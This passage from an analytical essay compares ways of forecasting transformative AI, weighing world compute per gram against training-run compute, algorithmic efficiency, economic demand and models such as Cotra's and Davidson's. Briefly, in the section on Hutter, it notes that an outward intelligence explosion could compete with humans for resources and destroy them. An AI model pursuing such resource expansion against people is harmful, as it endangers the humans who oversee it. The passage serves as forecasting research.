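GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, tested this relationship because it used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its compute predicted, although many people found it disappointing. The scores are consistent with this finding, since GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-4.5 has 2.09, a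 gain of 0.49 where compute alone would give 0.39.

More training compute makes models more capable, at least on benchmarks. This premise fails when a forecaster uses the world's total compute in place of the compute of a particular training run.

### Better algorithms and data

The same capability takes less computation every year. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by about 0.3 a year among the leading models. Dividing by k gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the training compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. The result is very sensitive to k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families. With the uncertainty included, the estimates run from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year.

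Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. An earlier paper, co-written by Ho in 2024, found a threefold fall each year in pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures close to that, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and gets a median of 16-fold a year, or 60-fold with subjective weights on the capability levels.

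| Fall in training compute needed, per year | Years until effective compute is 1,000 times today's |
|---|---|
| None (hardware only) | 7.5 |
| 3-fold (Ho's 2024 paper) | 3.4 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 1.9 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted) | 1.4 |

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The table assumes that the number of operations in the largest training runs grows 2.5-fold a year, as the speed of the leading supercomputers does. A forecast that counts only hardware, such as Stross's, corresponds to the first row, where progress is at most half as fast as in any other row.

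The highest figures can't describe a lasting trend. After ten years of 60-fold annual gains, a training run that takes 10^27 operations today would take fewer than two billion, which an H100 does in about two microseconds. MIRI's method measures catch-up, which is how quickly smaller training runs match a level already reached. Some of that comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one and usually don't count the larger one's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. A participant in the LessWrong discussion, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, also thought the estimate too high. MIRI expects a gain of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

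Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, but suggests that new algorithms probably don't explain most of the improvement. Better training data probably contributes a great deal. Some algorithms also save more computation in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but no experiment went beyond 10^18.

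If that pattern holds, growth in hardware causes some of the measured gains in efficiency, so the two can't simply be multiplied, as they are in the table. This slightly strengthens the case for hardware, but the pattern again concerns the size of the largest runs, not the world total.

### GPT-4.5 against GPT-5

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the later stage in which a model learns such things as reasoning through a problem before it answers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue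 the pattern.

GPT-5 was nevertheless much stronger. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it scores 2.65 in its "high" setting, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. They estimate from these scores that GPT-4.5 can complete tasks that take a person about 23 minutes, and GPT-5 tasks that take about three hours. Raising GPT-4.5 to GPT-5's score without changing its methods would have taken about 28 times as much training compute.

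The comparison favors GPT-5 somewhat, because the high setting lets it use more computation on each answer. Computation still mattered, but OpenAI got more from it by using it differently. A forecaster who ranked the two models by training operations would have put them in the wrong order.

Even a single company's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or training the models it released.

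### One training run in a solar system

At peak speed, the AI chips installed by mid-2026 could do 10^27 operations in about nine hours. Large runs achieve about 40% of peak speed, at which the same chips would need about a day. A developer who spread those operations over three months would use about 1% of the world's AI compute during that time.

Such a run comes to 5 × 10^-17 MIPS per gram when averaged over the planets. The system-wide density would be the same whether the run failed or produced the first transformative AI. The other 99% of the chips could also double in number without improving the model, for example if their owners used them to rank advertisements.

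### Faster minds and more intelligent ones

Adding up operations also does not distinguish speed from intelligence. Hutter (2012) separates the two in *Can Intelligence Explode?* by imagining a society of software minds in a simulated world. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice nothing and make the same decisions, only sooner by an outside clock.

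If only the minds speed up, they have longer to think about each thing they observe. Their decisions should improve, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. If the extra computing power is used to run more minds of the same kind, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

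Some tasks have a limit on how well they can be done. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't improve, however fast it thinks. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by brute force would take far too much computation, so faster machines can keep getting closer to it. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is above human intelligence in the real world. Hutter doubts that people are near the limit but can't rule it out.

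He also distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same quality. Both raise the system-wide density, so a figure in MIPS per gram of planet doesn't distinguish them. For people outside the machines, the inward kind would be a curiosity, while the outward kind would compete with them for resources and could destroy them.

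Hutter's distinction is less of a problem for forecasts based on training compute. The extra computation used to train GPT-4.5 produced a model that gives different and usually better answers than GPT-4, not just the same answers faster. But the distinction is a serious problem for forecasts based on the world's total computation, because that total counts running a billion copies of a weak model as equal to training one strong model.

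*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) makes a similar point with an idea adapted from Vinge, that a dog who thinks faster still won't play chess. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway exponential growth in its intelligence would follow. Two of his other arguments concern hardware.

Returns to improving AI may diminish. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, an infinite number of generations may do no more than double the original intelligence. Computational complexity may also limit progress. If solving a scheduling problem exactly takes twice as much work for each extra item, the 46 doublings between today's installed compute and 1 MIPS per gram would add only 46 items. Walsh concedes that AI mostly avoids this difficulty by accepting good approximate answers, but argues that some problems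 have none.

He also argued that a system can be good at a task without being good at improving itself. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, he wrote, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning. That observation is out of date, since language models now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. His distinction still matters, because writing code is only part of finding a better way to train a model.

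Walsh admits that whether there is "exponential growth in intelligence" depends on the scale used to measure it. In Ho and colleagues' results, for example, the best models' scores rise linearly, by 0.55 a year, but the corresponding task length grows exponentially, by a factor of 7.6 a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that task length could become infinite while other measures of intelligence stayed finite. A machine might be able to keep working on a task of any length without being especially clever.

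### Yudkowsky on returns to intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had already addressed the argument from diminishing returns. Yudkowsky believes an intelligence explosion is likely, but he doesn't think reaching a certain level of hardware would start it. He thinks it depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional intelligence an AI gets by using its intelligence to improve itself.

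He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction died away when k was below 1 and doubled every two minutes when k was 1.0006. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

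Fermi had calculated that k, the neutron multiplication factor, would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of his reactor. He could express the threshold as an amount of material because he understood what neutrons do in uranium. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well, and without such a theory there is no way to explain why a given number of MIPS per gram would be the threshold for transformative AI.

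If returns are logarithmic, so that each further gain takes exponentially more work, self-improvement fizzles out. Yudkowsky gives some evidence against assuming this. The human cortex has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but people get much more than four times as much done with it. In chess, a program called Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 on a computer that did 2.4 billion operations a second, while Deep Blue had been rated about 2,700 with 11.8 billion. (The figure for Deep Blue leaves out its special chess chips, so the real saving was larger.)

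These examples show that diminishing returns are not a general law, but they don't establish that an AI's returns would be high. Programmers improved the chess programs and evolution enlarged the brain, so neither example shows a system improving itself. Yudkowsky himself lists cases with very different growth curves and warns against picking a favourite.

Yudkowsky also once asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing power kept to the same trend after $1,000 computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would be what kept Moore's Law going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because faster researchers should speed up the trend, as they do in Moravec's equations. He also strongly disagreed with the chart's assumption that AI arrives when computers reach human-level computing power.

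### When computing changes the economy

Transformative AI is defined by its economic and social effects, and growth in computing produces those effects only if people find enough uses for it. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), a post by the economist John Quiggin, describes two possible outcomes of a thousandfold improvement in computers. Computers might do mostly what they do already, very fast and for almost nothing, in which case their contribution to economic growth would dwindle to zero. Or they might take over more and more of the economy, as they had already taken over photography and music, and those parts would then grow as fast as computing does.

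Whether total spending on computing rises or falls as the price drops depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people increase their use of computing when its price falls by 1%. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and spending rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises by only 41% and spending falls by 29%. After ten halvings, spending is 32 times its original level in the first case and 1/32 of it in the second, although computers have improved equally in both.

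A sector's share of the economy determines how much its growth lifts the total. Quiggin's example of fast growth is digital communications, where progress jumped to 70% a year around 1990. If a sector growing that fast makes up 5% of the economy and the rest grows 2% a year, the economy grows 5.4% a year. If it makes up half, the economy grows 36%.

Quiggin thought in 2005 that the elasticity was slightly above one. Attributing the recent 70% rise in cloud companies' spending entirely to the 49% annual gain in speed per dollar would give an elasticity of about 2.3. That overstates the effect of falling prices, because companies are also buying chips in the hope that AI will become more useful. The spending is still only about 1% of world output. If AI doesn't become more useful, installed compute could keep rising for a few years with little effect on the rest of the economy.

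### How current forecasts use compute

Forecasters still use computation to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, but they start from the amount needed to train a single model. In the best-known example, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the training compute that a transformative model would need, using several biological comparisons that she called anchors. The simplest is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. At 10^15 operations per second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, this comes to 10^24 operations. The most demanding anchor covers all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations.

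She then estimated when someone could afford such a run, given the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount developers would be willing to spend. Her median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and Epoch AI thinks her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s. The original date was late partly because she underestimated how quickly software would improve.

Training GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 operations, ten times the lifetime anchor, but GPT-4 wasn't transformative. Cotra had given this anchor little weight. Her most demanding anchor, evolution, requires 10^41 operations, which machines at Stross's threshold of 1 MIPS per gram could do in about ten hours. Computing capacity would therefore be enough to meet even that anchor long before it reached Stross's threshold.

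Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives the training requirement from the performance of language models instead of from biology. It starts with the efficiency gain measured in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, then applies a multiplier because progress towards transformative models may be faster or slower than in vision.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model forecasts a gradual automation of tasks rather than a single arrival date. Davidson estimates how much effective compute AI needs to do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, and how much it needs to do all of it. Progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, including research, so the time between the two levels depends partly on this feedback.

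In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson, at the research organisation Forethought, asked whether the feedback could work through software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on the return to software research, which is 1 if doubling the total research effort so far doubles efficiency. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and dies away if it is below. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI's essay, many of them assume efficiency grows only threefold a year, which makes the return look too low, but they also count gains that may come from larger training runs rather than research, which makes it look too high. The essay leans against runaway acceleration but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15%.

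The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts from the length of task that AI can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. They then model when AI could do all of a company's programming, and how quickly it would go on to acquire the judgement to choose good experiments. The warning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies here, since the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't guarantee better judgement.

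| Forecast | Inputs that a per-gram forecast lacks |
|---|---|
| Cotra | Compute needed to train one model, algorithmic efficiency, price of compute, spending on the largest run |
| Direct Approach | Training requirement derived from language models, efficiency gains, how far gains in vision carry over |
| Davidson | Share of tasks AI can do, compute gap between partial and full automation, feedback from AI research |
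| Forethought | Return to software research, with the amount of hardware held fixed |
| AI Futures Project | Length of task AI can complete, research judgement, compute for experiments |

Many of these inputs are guesses, so the forecasts are uncertain too. But new evidence can correct them, as it did when Cotra changed her forecast date after seeing faster progress in software. By contrast, no result from an AI laboratory could show that the figure of 1 MIPS per gram should have been 10.

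Surveys are another way to forecast, and they give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting contests. To meet the survey's definition, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it could transform the economy before then. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

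Even the experts' date of 2050 is well before the solar system would reach the threshold of 1 MIPS per gram. In 2050 it would still fall short by a factor of about 30,000 if installed compute kept doubling every nine months, or about 26 billion if it doubled every two years.
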